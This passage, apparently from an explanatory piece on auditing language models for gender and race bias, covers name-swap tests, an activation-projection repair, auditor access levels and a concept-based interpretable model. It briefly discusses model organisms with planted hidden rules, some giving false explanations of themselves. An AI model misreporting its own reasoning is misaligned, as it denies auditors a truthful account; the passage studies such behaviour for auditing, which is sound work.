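| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, the two attribution methods did best, and circuit tracing did no better than using no tool. This is not very surprising, because predicting these decisions mostly requires knowing which facts influence them.

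Even the attribution methods added little. A program that voted among all the decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored 77.1% on the models without explanations, although it had the advantage of being built for rules that were trees. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were missing or false, and the gap narrowed with more examples. An auditor who can run a model thousands of times therefore has less to gain from looking inside it, at least for rules this simple.

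Planted flaws may also be a poor guide to natural ones. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a different method because the originals had lost some of their general ability. The logit lens, an interpretability tool, tended to improve more at revealing a model's rule when the model regained more of that ability. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, and an auditor's success again depended partly on how well a model had kept its normal abilities. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will also help with natural ones, such as the nurse link.

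### Swapping names in job applications

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the nurse link affects software that summarises job applications for a hospital. The auditor can take several hundred applications from nurses, give each one a woman's name and then a man's, and do the same with applications from plumbers. After rating how favourable each summary is, the auditor calculates

nurse effect = (women's average − men's average, for nurses) − (women's average − men's average, for plumbers)

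If the averages are 7.4 and 7.0 for nurses and 6.8 and 6.7 for plumbers, the effect is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. We need to subtract the difference for plumbers because the model might favour women's names in every job.

The auditor also needs to know how much the output changes for other reasons. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries on measures such as tone and reading time. Up to 20% of its statistical tests found a difference between Black and White names, but only up to 3% found one between men's and women's names. In a separate test, models ranked job applications, and changing the name moved an average of 46% of the top five below fifth place. Typing errors or a different name from the same group sometimes had a similar effect, so an auditor who didn't check for this could mistake general instability for bias.

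Average ratings can also hide a problem. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) used four models to generate nearly a million summaries for *Bias in the Tails*, changing only the applicant's name. Each summary had three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job. The facts stayed largely the same, but the assessment occasionally changed a lot. The models were instructed to write "they", and no summary contained a gendered pronoun, so an auditor who only counted "she" and "he" would have missed these changes.

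Two of the four models then played the recruiter and rated each applicant from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two versions of an application got different decisions with a pass mark of 6.

| What the recruiter model saw | GPT-4o mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The assessment sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When GPT-4o mini saw only the assessment, no group had a significant advantage on average, so comparing group averages would not have revealed the instability. The names were often not the underlying cause of that instability. Of the cases where a new name sharply changed the assessment, 72% to 88% also changed sharply when the researchers reran the same name. The auditor can use such repeat runs to find applications that a person should check.

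None of this requires a theory of the model's internals. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs show no meaningful difference, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar applications would show one (the usual approximation is 3 divided by the number of pairs). But the result doesn't explain why the model behaves this way.

### Untested inputs and claimed repairs

The 0.3% also applies only to applications and instructions like those in the test. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found very little bias in a simple name-swapping test when models were told not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, made interview rates differ by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.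 An auditor who ran only the simple test would have approved the instruction not to discriminate, even though it failed under more realistic conditions.

Karvonen and Marks then tried an internal repair. They calculated a direction for gender and another for race from the difference between average hidden states, and moved every hidden state to the midpoint along each direction:

h′ = h + (m − h·u)u

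Here u is the direction scaled to length 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. Every applicant then has the same value along u. The gaps shrank to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1, although the directions came from a separate, artificial set of texts. General knowledge scores fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by up to 3.7% for others.

This is good evidence that internal information can be useful, even without a circuit. The researchers still had to run the model on many applications to show that the repair worked. If a company claims to have removed the nurse link, name swaps can reveal a failure, but passing them doesn't show whether the link is gone or just has no effect in the tested conditions. Evidence about the internal change would help, especially if the company says the repair will hold for untested applications. A single circuit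 diagram would not be enough, because Mahale's circuits varied so much with the analyst's settings.

The auditor could reasonably start by testing name swaps and move on to internal analysis only if doubt remains about inputs that tests can't cover.

### What an auditor can get access to

An auditor may not have that choice, because the methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | Access required |
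|---|---|
| Swapping names, or asking the model for an explanation | Prompts and outputs |
| Comparing the probabilities of "she" and "he" | Output probabilities |
| Gradients, probes, patching and circuits | Parameters and hidden states |
| Searching the training data | The training texts |
| Influence functions | The training texts and the parameters |

People call the first kind black-box access and the third white-box access, but "grey-box" has no single meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means having the logs and instructions of a system in use but not the model's internals, as a company does when it runs someone else's model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), it includes limited access to hidden states. An auditor who is promised grey-box access should ask whether it includes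 hidden states.

Outside auditors usually have the least access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), their access to leading models depends on the developer and often consists only of sending prompts and reading outputs. That is enough to run name swaps, though request limits can prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. If the hospital's software uses an open-weight model that the supplier hasn't modified, the auditor can download it and examine its hidden states. Tracing the nurse link to its source would still require the training texts.

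### A model with concepts built in

Some developers want to make reverse engineering unnecessary. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that reports which concepts contributed to each output. They work for Guide Labs, which built the model and also employs Nguyen, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

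The team first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. They then placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the step that produces word scores. The module divides the final hidden state into named concepts, an unnamed part and a remainder, which add up to the score:

score for "she" = contributions of named concepts + contribution of the unnamed part + remainder

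If the gap between "she" and "he" is 2.0, the concept "women" might contribute 1.2, "nursing" 0.5 and everything else 0.3. These contributions add up exactly to the gap. The concepts are part of the calculation, so a developer can change the output directly by weakening one.

Steerling-8B also has a better baseline for word scores. It was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so the marker for a missing word appeared often during training. Replacing "nurse" with this marker therefore gives the model an input like those it was trained on.

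Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard tests, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the concept module itself affects performance. A better comparison is between models trained with and without the module at several sizes. There, the module caused a small loss of performance that did not grow as training computation increased roughly a thousandfold. These results are encouraging, but the largest leading models are far bigger, and labelling the training text adds expense.

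The concept scores give only part of a mechanistic answer. They show how concepts in the final hidden state affect the choice of "she", but the module comes after all the transformer layers, so a researcher would still have to trace those layers to learn how "nurse" activated "women". Two models could produce the same concept values through different internal steps, just as models A and B produced the same word scores. The concept names may also be incomplete, since a concept labelled "nursing" could carry information about gender.
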